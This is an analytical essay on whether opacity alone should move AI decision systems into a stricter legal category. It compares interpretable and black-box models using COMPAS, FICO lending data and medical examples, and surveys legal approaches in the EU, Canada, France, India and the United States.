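# Should opacity itself move an AI system into a stricter legal category?

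## What opacity means and how law can respond to it

A decision system is opaque to a person when that person cannot see or follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Lenders, hospitals, brokers and government departments use such systems, and a few laws treat a system more strictly solely because it is opaque. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether laws should do this, partly because the word "opacity" covers conditions with very little in common.

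A trading service might sell buy and sell signals for a stock index fund but keep the rule behind them secret. The rule could be simple: buy when the average price over the last 50 days rises above the average over the last 200, and sell when it falls below. Subscribers see only the signals, but they would understand the rule in seconds if the seller disclosed it. A neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, can be opaque even when its developer has published every weight (the numbers set by training). Anyone can download the network and redo the arithmetic for any output, but this would not tell them, in terms a person can use, why it turned down one loan applicant and accepted the next. More disclosure would not help, because the developer has already published the whole network.

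### Opaque to whom?

Discussions of opacity usually start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine thinks*, which separates three forms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. Calling a system opaque, in any of Burrell's three senses, is therefore incomplete without specifying to whom.

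When the trading service's rule is secret, the developer knows it, but the subscriber and the broker who passes the orders on do not, and neither does the regulator until it uses its power to demand the rule. This report calls this condition undisclosed logic. Müller's example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", when the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that legislatures can remove this barrier whenever they choose, by mandating disclosure, giving auditors access or creating exceptions to trade-secret law. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for disclosing different information to the people a system judges, the wider public and commercial competitors.

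Opacity from a lack of expertise is different because it depends on the reader. If the trading service published its rule as source code, a programmer could read it, but many of its customers still could not. A statistician may fully understand a hospital's risk formula, while a physician understands only part of it and the patient none. Teaching helps, and so does an intermediary. Recent legal writing tends to omit this kind of opacity. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, names complexity and proprietary withholding as the sources, and Cofone and Strandburg likewise use two categories, deliberate and technical. The omission matters because when a legal test depends on whether a professional can understand the software, the result depends partly on the professional's training.

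A model can be too complex for anyone to understand, including its developer. In this report, an inscrutable model is one that a person cannot follow even when its owner shows it in full. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists users, regulators and designers among those who cannot understand such systems from the information available to them. But complexity is a matter of degree. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) puts the boundary between "glass-box" and "black-box" systems on a spectrum, with expert inspection becoming infeasible somewhere along it. A legal rule that sorts systems into two categories has to draw a line on that spectrum, and nobody has found a natural place for it.

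Complexity is also a weaker reason for withholding information than developers sometimes claim. Cofone and Strandburg argue that commentators overstate its importance, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design parameters.

The two conditions often occur together, and the phrase "black box" does not distinguish them. One example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and that United States courts use in bail, parole and sentencing decisions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe it as proprietary, with a formula that no outsider knows and that could require more than 130 variables. They also report that it seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree using a couple of variables. If they are right, the complexity did not improve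 accuracy, and the courts could have spared defendants the secrecy.

### A model people can follow, and an explanation added afterwards

Suppose a lender decides small loans with this invented scorecard, approving anyone who reaches 60 points.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 2 years: 0; 2 years or more: 15 |
| Missed payments in the past year | two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 40 |
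| Share of credit limit in use | over 70%: 0; 30–70%: 15; under 30%: 30 |

An applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and half of the credit limit in use gets 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 points, which is 15 too few, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant can check the sum and work out that bringing credit use under 30% would add exactly the 15 missing points. The scorecard is an interpretable model because a person can follow how it computes its output. It may still be a bad model. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, and may well lead users to distrust them.

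A competing lender uses a boosted-tree model. Training starts with one small decision tree, which uses a few yes-or-no questions about the applicant to produce a number. Each later tree is trained to correct the errors that remain, until there are perhaps 500 trees drawing on 80 variables. The applicant's score is the sum of the 500 numbers. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum is hard to interpret because the same variable appears in hundreds of trees, and its effect in each depends on the answers to other questions.

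To give a refused applicant reasons, the second lender can run a separate method on the model to produce a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, records the score the boosted model gives each copy, and fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The lender then reads off the formula's largest terms, such as "credit use" and "missed payments". These terms describe the boosted model only as well as the formula imitates it near this applicant. A post-hoc explanation can therefore read smoothly without being faithful, that is, without naming what actually drove the output.

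COMPAS is an example from outside lending. Rudin and colleagues say that the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of the program in which race was an important variable, and wrongly inferred from it that race mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself. They describe COMPAS's actual dependence on race as unclear.

Interpretability has no single measure. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Formally, the modeller picks the model that minimises the sum of its average error on the data and a constant *C* times a penalty for being hard to understand. A larger *C* favours models that are easier to understand, but may increase error. For a table of loan data, the penalty might count the variables the model uses, but this would not work for photographs, because a classifier that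 used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

The kind of explanation needed depends on the audience as much as on the field. Carlos Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that people need different kinds of explanation depending on why they are dealing with a system. The refused applicant wants to know what to change, a regulator may want to know whether the model disadvantages women, and a developer wants to find a bug. A single explanation of the boosted model is unlikely to serve all of them.

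### Four legal responses

The bluntest legal response is to move opaque systems into a stricter category. Under such a rule, called an opacity trigger, a product people cannot follow carries heavier duties than one they can, even if both do the same job equally well. India's securities regulator, in a circular that TaxGuru (2025) reprints, requires the provider of a trading algorithm to register as a research analyst if users do not know the algorithm's logic and cannot replicate it. United States law can regulate software that advises clinicians as a medical device when they cannot independently review the basis of the advice.

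Opacity can instead add points to a risk score. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they automate an administrative decision. The score places the project in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. In the May 2026 version, nine questions about the algorithm are worth up to 15 of the 169 risk points, or about 9%. Only some of these questions concern whether the system can explain its outputs; others ask, for example, whether it keeps learning in use. The lowest level covers scores up to 25%, so opacity cannot move a project out of that level unless other risks have already brought its score close to 25%. An earlier version had two questions about the algorithm, one on secrecy and one on explainability, worth up to 6 of 126 points.

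The accuracy of a scoring system depends on the answers that departments enter. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts employment insurance recalculations by whether the benefit will rise, fall or stay the same. The model is a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees and which computer scientists usually count as a black box. The department answered "No" to the statement that the process would be difficult to interpret or explain, and scored zero on that item. Perhaps the staff meant that the technique is well known. But the department also answered "No" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions when required. The first answer may have affected the project's classification, because the project scored 30 points and was placed in the lowest level. If the form used the 126-point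 scale, as its pair of algorithm questions suggests, that is about 24%, and three more points would have moved the project into the next level.

A legislature can also leave the developer's duties before sale unchanged and instead change who has to prove what after something goes wrong. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, according to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, or both, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. Machine learning is one of the factors a court may weigh. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive makes sellers of AI agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It would therefore not help a subscriber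 who lost savings through the two-line trading rule.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split over them as of late October. Cofone and Strandburg propose shifting a different burden, that of justifying secrecy. Large disparities between social groups, or errors that fall mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation using the system would have to rebut.

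The remaining response gives opacity no legal effect, because the same duty applies to every system. United States credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons, whether a scorecard or a boosted-tree model made the decision. Such a duty can still be harder to meet with an opaque model, depending on how much explanation it requires. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts European explanation duties into four levels: the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way the features combined, and the whole model. The scorecard satisfies every level. The boosted-tree model can meet the lowest with a standard measure of which variables matter most, and LIME offers some insight into how features combined in one case. Bibal and colleagues conclude that only interpretable models can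 meet the highest level.

So a duty that applies to everyone can keep inscrutable models out of a market without mentioning them, if legislators make it demanding enough. Their example of the top level is less convincing than the ladder itself. It is a European rule that lets financial regulators demand a description of a firm's algorithmic trading strategies and further information about its systems. A firm could presumably describe its strategy even if nobody could follow its model.

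### Why law licenses people

The law has long dealt with human professionals whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. A radiologist who calls a shadow on a scan harmless can give reasons, possibly good ones, but neither the radiologist nor the patient can trace every step from the image to the diagnosis. Müller remarks that human abilities in this regard are "not too impressive". The patient usually cannot judge the diagnosis by its outcome either, since people sometimes recover despite poor care or die despite excellent care.

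Legislatures have responded by checking the professional. Schooling and examinations keep many incompetent people from practising. A disciplinary board can take a licence away, and a court can award damages when a professional falls below the standard of a competent colleague. None of this requires anyone to reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular judgment. These checks rely on training carrying over to new cases and on the professional having a livelihood to lose.

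Software has no livelihood to lose, so a legislature that wants to borrow this arrangement must find a licensed or registered person to answer personally for the decision or the product. It must also decide what role that person has in relation to the system. Under the Indian rule, the person is the registered analyst who supplies the product. United States medical software law relies on the clinician who uses the product, who already holds a licence and reads the advice before acting on it. United States credit law doesn't require an individual to answer for the model, but the lender, as a firm, owes the applicant reasons.

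## The case for putting opaque systems in a stricter category

People who want opacity itself to move a system into a stricter category usually argue that it hides errors and stops the people affected from challenging a decision. Testing the outputs doesn't fully make up for this, they say, because tests miss rare cases and conditions change afterwards. They add that the developer often chose opacity, and could often have built an interpretable model that worked just as well, so the developer should bear the extra burden. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the fullest version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The argument depends mostly on the claim about interpretable alternatives, which is true for some kinds of data and false for others.

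### Hidden errors and blocked challenges

COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how opacity can hide typing errors. Rudin reports that such errors seem to be common and sometimes determine bail outcomes. Suppose clerks mistype 1% of entries at random. A form with 130 entries then has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three entries has a 3% chance. Defendants who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether a mistake changed their score. Judges may also misread the score. Rudin thinks many may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which they have to weigh separately.

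Complexity can also hide errors. John Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a network can do well on test images but badly at a hospital with different machines.

Opacity also matters in court because appeals depend on reasons. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) notes that higher courts look for errors in the reasons a judge gives, and that giving none can be a ground of appeal. Its example is Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge relied on COMPAS and whose appeal almost reached the United States Supreme Court. ASCL's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* adds that some legal decisions require an individual assessment, which a forecast from a larger set of cases does not provide. This objection, however, applies equally to a scorecard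 anyone can read.

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter in a volume Kevin Werbach edited, argues that transparency and explanation have serious limits in medicine, law and financial advice, and that designers should make systems contestable instead. Defendants with a right to see and correct the data entered about them could fix a typing error without understanding the formula. Judges could learn from one printed sentence that COMPAS ignores the current crime.

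The reply is that people can only contest what they have some reason to suspect, and no patient would suspect a printed word on a scan. But Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the "portable" problem. So these examples make a strong case against undisclosed logic, but a weaker one against inscrutable models whose developers disclose the inputs and search for this kind of error.

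### What outcome tests miss

A regulator could leave the system opaque and measure how well it performs. Tatiana Dancy (2023), in *Artificial Justice*, argues that this is enough. On her view, to justify using an algorithm, people need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error, and they can learn both from statistics. If the algorithm predicts what someone will do, people also need to know which facts influence the output. They can learn this too without inspecting the algorithm's internals, by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

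Both kinds of test can miss failures. If a hospital tries a system on 3,000 scans and never sees a particular failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure affects fewer than about one scan in 1,000. A hospital network that reads a million scans a year could still encounter that failure hundreds of times.

Conditions also change after a system is tested. Rudin and colleagues describe clinics that use black-box models in IVF. Staff cannot detect a model's errors as they happen, so a clinic may have to pay for an environment similar to the one where the developer trained it. They also describe a reported performance figure in IVF that was too high because the test sample contained many obvious cases.

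A test score can also mislead because of target leakage, where the inputs partly give away the answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes this problem. For example, a model that predicted heart disease from whether people take heart medication would score well but be nearly useless for finding undiagnosed patients. Anyone reading an interpretable model would probably notice that medication had a very large weight. Testers can also detect leakage by changing the inputs, but only if they think of the right one, and a scan has no separate input for whether it was taken on a portable machine.

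Interpretable models also fail under new conditions, but people can find the cause sooner. Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. This is a practitioner's experience of one project, with no parallel team using black boxes for comparison, but it gives developers a good reason to want models they can read. It doesn't refute Dancy, who could ask for more testing on later data and at new sites.

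### Opacity as a choice

A penalty for opacity would be hard to defend if developers could not avoid it. Cofone argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that they usually can. The paper opens with nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and patients lost coverage for care that their doctors considered necessary. The target could have done similar damage if the tool had been a readable scorecard, although patients might have found that easier to dispute.

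Companies can have a commercial motive to keep their models opaque. Rudin points out that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple published formula instead. If a complicated score contains an error, a prisoner may serve extra years because of it, while the company keeps the income. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) built a readable credit model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, but conceded that such a model is "not usually desirable from a business perspective".

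Companies answer that secrecy keeps people from gaming their systems. Rudin replies that gaming should do little harm to a well-designed score, since borrowers who improve their credit scores should be becoming more creditworthy. That argument works for paying off debts, but less well for a fraud filter, where someone who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Secrecy can also help fund useful products. Rudin allows that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air-quality technology if it had been forced to disclose its models, but also notes that its proprietary model rated the air as good during California's 2018 wildfires, while people were finding ash on their cars.

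In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018) objects on technical grounds that deep neural networks may become less transparent as they improve, so a minimum transparency standard would be "tantamount to a prohibition on improvement". Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues instead that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. If Kroll is right, developers have less excuse for opacity. But even if Bathaee is right, developers still choose whether to use a neural network, and how blameworthy that choice is depends on which alternatives would have worked.

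### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting good alternatives is the "Rashomon set", a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. The set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Limited data often cannot distinguish between these models, so the set may be large and varied. If so, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin conjectures that this happens often, but developers have to find out whether it holds for a given problem by trying to build a simple model that performs well.

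The best-known test compared COMPAS with short lists of if-then rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best such list. In this test, it added a rule only if the rule cut the error by at least half a percentage point. One list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Over ten test splits of data that ProPublica had collected in Florida, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

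The two methods performed equally, at a fairly low level. Both also wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants, so being able to read the rules did not remove the disparity. The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than people often assume. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The test therefore compared a short open formula with a long secret one, not with an inscrutable model.

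The credit-scoring company FICO provided a better test in 2018. It released data on home equity credit lines, with 23 features for each applicant, and asked researchers to predict repayment and explain their predictions. Chen and colleagues sorted the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each feature adds or subtracts points. An external risk estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points towards default, for instance, and one above 80 subtracts 1.094. The points in each group produce a small prediction *r* between 0 and 1, and the final risk is

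σ(*b* + α₁*r*₁ + α₂*r*₂ + … + α₁₀*r*₁₀),

where the α's are weights, *b* is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability. A loan officer with a calculator could follow every step. The entry won a prize, even though, by Rudin's account, FICO had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compared this model with others on the same data. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Prepared" means the researchers first split each feature into useful ranges.

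| Model | Can a person follow it? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), prepared data | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original data | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Best neural network, prepared data | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, prepared data | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression, original data | Yes | 69.9% | 0.771 |
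| Very short rule sets | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The additive model's lead is smaller than the variation of about two percentage points between test splits, so this is another tie. Preparing the data mattered more than choosing between a readable and an unreadable model.

The last row gives Rudin's side weaker support. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a rule set from the same method that reached 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model. It has only two rules of three conditions each, so a customer could memorise it, but its AUC of 0.621 means that it ranks applicants badly. A lender that only accepts or refuses applicants might tolerate this, but one that sets interest rates by risk could not. How much performance a lender loses by using an interpretable model depends on how simple the model has to be and on what the lender uses it for.

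Recent comparisons on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts such as age or income, mostly agree. Many of them use the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds the results, so a person can inspect each curve. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, this model scored 0.8430, as did XGBoost. A neural network scored 0.8432, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine processed data on 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

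*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also calls the explainable boosting machine competitive with XGBoost and random forests, although its baseline comes from the documentation for the method's own software package. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an interpretable transformer, a type of neural network, performs about as well as its black-box counterpart on tabular data.

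Some results point the other way. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a new neural method that beat the established interpretable models on nearly every data set tested, so those models were less accurate than they could have been. The paper classes the new method as interpretable too, but it scored slightly below XGBoost on three data sets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. It also reviews a study of policy settings that found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. A statute that requires models to be "interpretable" may therefore not make them easier to explain.

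The premise holds up well for tabular data. An interpretable model is usually no more than a percentage point or two less accurate than an opaque one, provided that the developer picks a good interpretable method and prepares the data carefully.

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently have the advantage for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own and the model has to build its own features. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, states more generally that greater complexity can bring greater accuracy when the pattern is complex and the data are plentiful.

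For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies by comparison. To identify a bird, it matches parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, to typical parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a person can see that the program matched two throats without being able to follow why it scored them as alike. This explains more than a black box does, but much less than a scorecard. No comparable substitute exists for models that handle free text. A points table cannot summarise a discharge letter, and the language models that can do it have billions of weights.

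### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal is a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Rudin suggests replacing lost licence fees by paying the creator of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. The mandate would probably end the sale of black-box recidivism scores and might end the sale of black-box credit scores. Rudin warns that if legislators applied it too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning would help.

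The weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers and regulators could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability. Developers would also have to try interpretable methods, which many currently skip.

Both proposals depend on the stakes as well as on opacity. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output afterwards. The mandate would also allow an opaque model if no interpretable model performs as well.

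The phrase "same level of performance" is hard to apply. On the FICO data, the short rule sets are close to XGBoost in accuracy but far worse in AUC, so the choice of measure could decide the legal result. The reporting duty is also easy to manipulate. A lender that wanted to keep XGBoost could report 73.2% for it and 69.9% for logistic regression on the original data, without mentioning that preparing the data closes nearly the whole gap. A regulator cannot simply name the right comparison in advance, either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found a predictable ranking for tasks that estimate a quantity, but not for classification, which includes approving or refusing a loan. Rudin relies on the risk of criticism to keep developers honest, but that would work only if outsiders could get the data and rerun the comparison.

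Bathaee objects to transparency standards in general, arguing that they make regulators judge design, which developers do better, and impose compliance costs that large firms can afford but start-ups may not. The economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess similarly warn that limiting lenders to simple models can sacrifice too much. The cost objection is weak against a reporting duty for tabular data, because free software already fits explainable boosting machines. A study of 216 data sets found that methods designed to produce very sparse models take significantly longer to train, but the extra time matters little for a loan or bail decision.

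The case for placing the burden of stricter rules on the developer is strongest where an equally good interpretable model exists, because the developer then gives up only the profits of secrecy. If no such model exists, a stricter category may delay or remove a product that works better than any alternative, and patients would bear part of that loss. Supporters then need another justification, such as the danger of what the system is used for.

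### Grades of opacity

The lawyer Andrew Tutt treats opacity as a matter of degree. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. The agency could grade algorithms by how predictable, explainable and generally intelligent they are. Type 0, the "white box", follows fixed instructions. Type 1, the "grey box", has some randomness that is easy to predict and explain. Type 2, the "black box", has emergent properties that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Types 3 and 4 are machines that match human intelligence and machines that can improve themselves. Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types would face scrutiny, and some would need approval before sale.

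Tutt's scale has problems as a legal test. Its top two grades measure capability, and a very capable system might be more or less opaque than a Type 2 system. The bottom grade covers entirely deterministic systems, which would include a trained boosted-tree model even though it is impossible to follow. Tutt presumably meant instructions that a person wrote.

Tutt compares algorithms to drugs, which often work for reasons nobody fully understands. In Tutt's scheme, opacity helps decide which algorithms go into the strict category, where approval would rest largely on performance. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, might have to show with 95% confidence that the car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A developer could therefore win approval without making the system any clearer.

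Bathaee would adjust liability after harm on a sliding scale, based on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it, and would leave the rules that apply before sale unchanged. United States courts often ask what a defendant intended or could foresee, and these questions have no good answer when the defendant relied on a system nobody can understand.

| | Transparent system | Black box |
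|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the ordinary tests of intent and causation | Relying on a system without understanding it counts as evidence about the user's intent and about whether the harm was foreseeable |
| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the creator or user was negligent, as with an employer who supervises staff badly | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency |

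Suppose a bank uses an opaque program to value the homes that secure its mortgages, and investors lose money because the values were wrong. Bathaee would hold the bank liable if it had relied on the program unreasonably, for instance by ignoring strange results or skipping tests. Where the law requires someone to justify a decision, Bathaee would also treat the use of an autonomous black box as initial evidence that the user had no sufficient justification beyond the program's past accuracy. The user would then have to prove otherwise.

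Under this approach, opacity should still put users of opaque systems at a disadvantage, but nobody has to classify products in advance. However, it works only after someone has noticed the harm and sued. If opacity hides errors as effectively as Rudin says, many victims will never sue.

### France's limit on self-learning algorithms

France has gone further than any of these proposals, but in a narrow area. A 2018 data protection law allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Challengers argued to the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, that self-learning algorithms could make decisions by rules the authority itself did not know. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the provision but set limits in its reasoning.

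The authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision without the responsible authority's control and validation. A file that the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) compiled for a later case still lists this ruling among its precedents on algorithms.

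The prohibition covers only systems that change their rules without official validation, so it does not ban machine learning in government. An authority could comply with it by training a neural network, checking it and freezing it. The prohibition would, however, cover even an easily read scorecard if it adjusted its own points every night without approval. For a frozen network, the duty to explain in detail is harder to satisfy. The Council did not say how much detail is enough, but a list of influential variables from a post-hoc method arguably does not explain how the system handled the case.

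The Council held that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. People can also appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying only on the algorithm, and a court can demand the algorithm's characteristics. But these limits apply only when the algorithm decides by itself, so an authority can avoid them by having an official make the final decision. The Council's reasoning on this point did not specify how closely that official must examine the output.

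## The case for classifying systems by harm and tested performance

Opponents of a stricter category for opaque systems would classify systems by their use and by the harm a mistake could do, and then require evidence that the dangerous ones work. On this view, a hospital may use a diagnostic program if trials show that it helps patients and should reject it if they show that it doesn't, whether or not anyone can follow how the program works. The argument comes mainly from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain.

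### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often know a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. By 2019 they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain.

Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

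London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Medical knowledge of causes is much less complete. London therefore trusts a careful trial over a plausible account of how a treatment works, and thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to deaths.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model may perform worse at the next site, and its developer may have changed it since the trial. To address this, London proposes approving a model only for the specific task that researchers tested, checking it on data from several settings, and continuing to audit it in use.

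A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for this view. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is all its data could support. It would be a mistake to use those predictions to decide who needs care, and a readable model might even encourage that mistake, because people may be tempted to treat a weight as a cause.

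London is right about the network, but the case shows how much depends on the choice of test. The network would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on past patients, because the test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care. A trial that used its scores to allocate beds could have exposed the danger, but only by putting some patients at risk. Someone reading the weights could have spotted the danger before any trial.

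### Explanations that mislead

Lawmakers who accept inscrutable models often ask for a post-hoc explanation as a compromise. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that, in medicine, this compromise can reduce accuracy and has little benefit. They object to a rule that would allow a black box onto the market only if a second algorithm can explain it, but they don't object to interpretable models in general.

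They argue that such an explanation produces "ersatz understanding", in which the doctor feels better informed even if the explanation is not faithful. If a few pixels of a scan change, the explanation may change completely, even when an expert can see no reason for it. After an accident, it may mislead investigators. A modern system may also chain several black boxes together, leaving investigators to combine several partial explanations.

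If a regulator approves only models that a simpler function can imitate closely, developers lose accuracy because they have to avoid highly nonlinear models. Babic and colleagues accept that the loss is small for structured patient records, which fits the results for tabular data. They expect a larger loss for images and genetic sequences.

Some critics of requiring explanations want well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for higher-risk devices, to measure how a system performs when its intended users operate it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator and other experts to review them. But most of the AI devices cleared in the United States by 2021 reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. If a regulator stopped requiring explanations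 before it required trials, it would have neither safeguard.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people instead need to be able to run the model whenever they like and see how it behaves. Heart patients, for example, gradually learn to rely on a pacemaker by checking their pulse after receiving it. But many people who face an automated decision cannot do this. A defendant cannot try out different answers on COMPAS. Shen's argument therefore supports opaque models only if outsiders can test them. Shen concedes that interpretability can help when testers have little data or have not settled exactly what the model should do.

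### A doctor and a model that give the same advice

Critics of opaque AI often assume that people can explain their own decisions, which Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) call a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A loan officer may decide largely on the first few seconds of meeting an applicant and find respectable reasons later. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges much as it affects jurors. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (summarised in Young, 2022).

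Zerilli and colleagues were responding to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could produce "a full and satisfactory explanation", even if this meant delaying neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but want the kind of explanation people give one another. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that long experience lowered the predicted risk of an accident and that frequent night trips raised it. It could add that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

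Under this approach, the level of scrutiny would depend on the stakes. Parole decisions and medical screening would need both certification and regular performance checks, whether a person or a machine did the work. Certification might be enough for ranking web pages. But if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, lawmakers could reasonably hold the machines to a higher standard.

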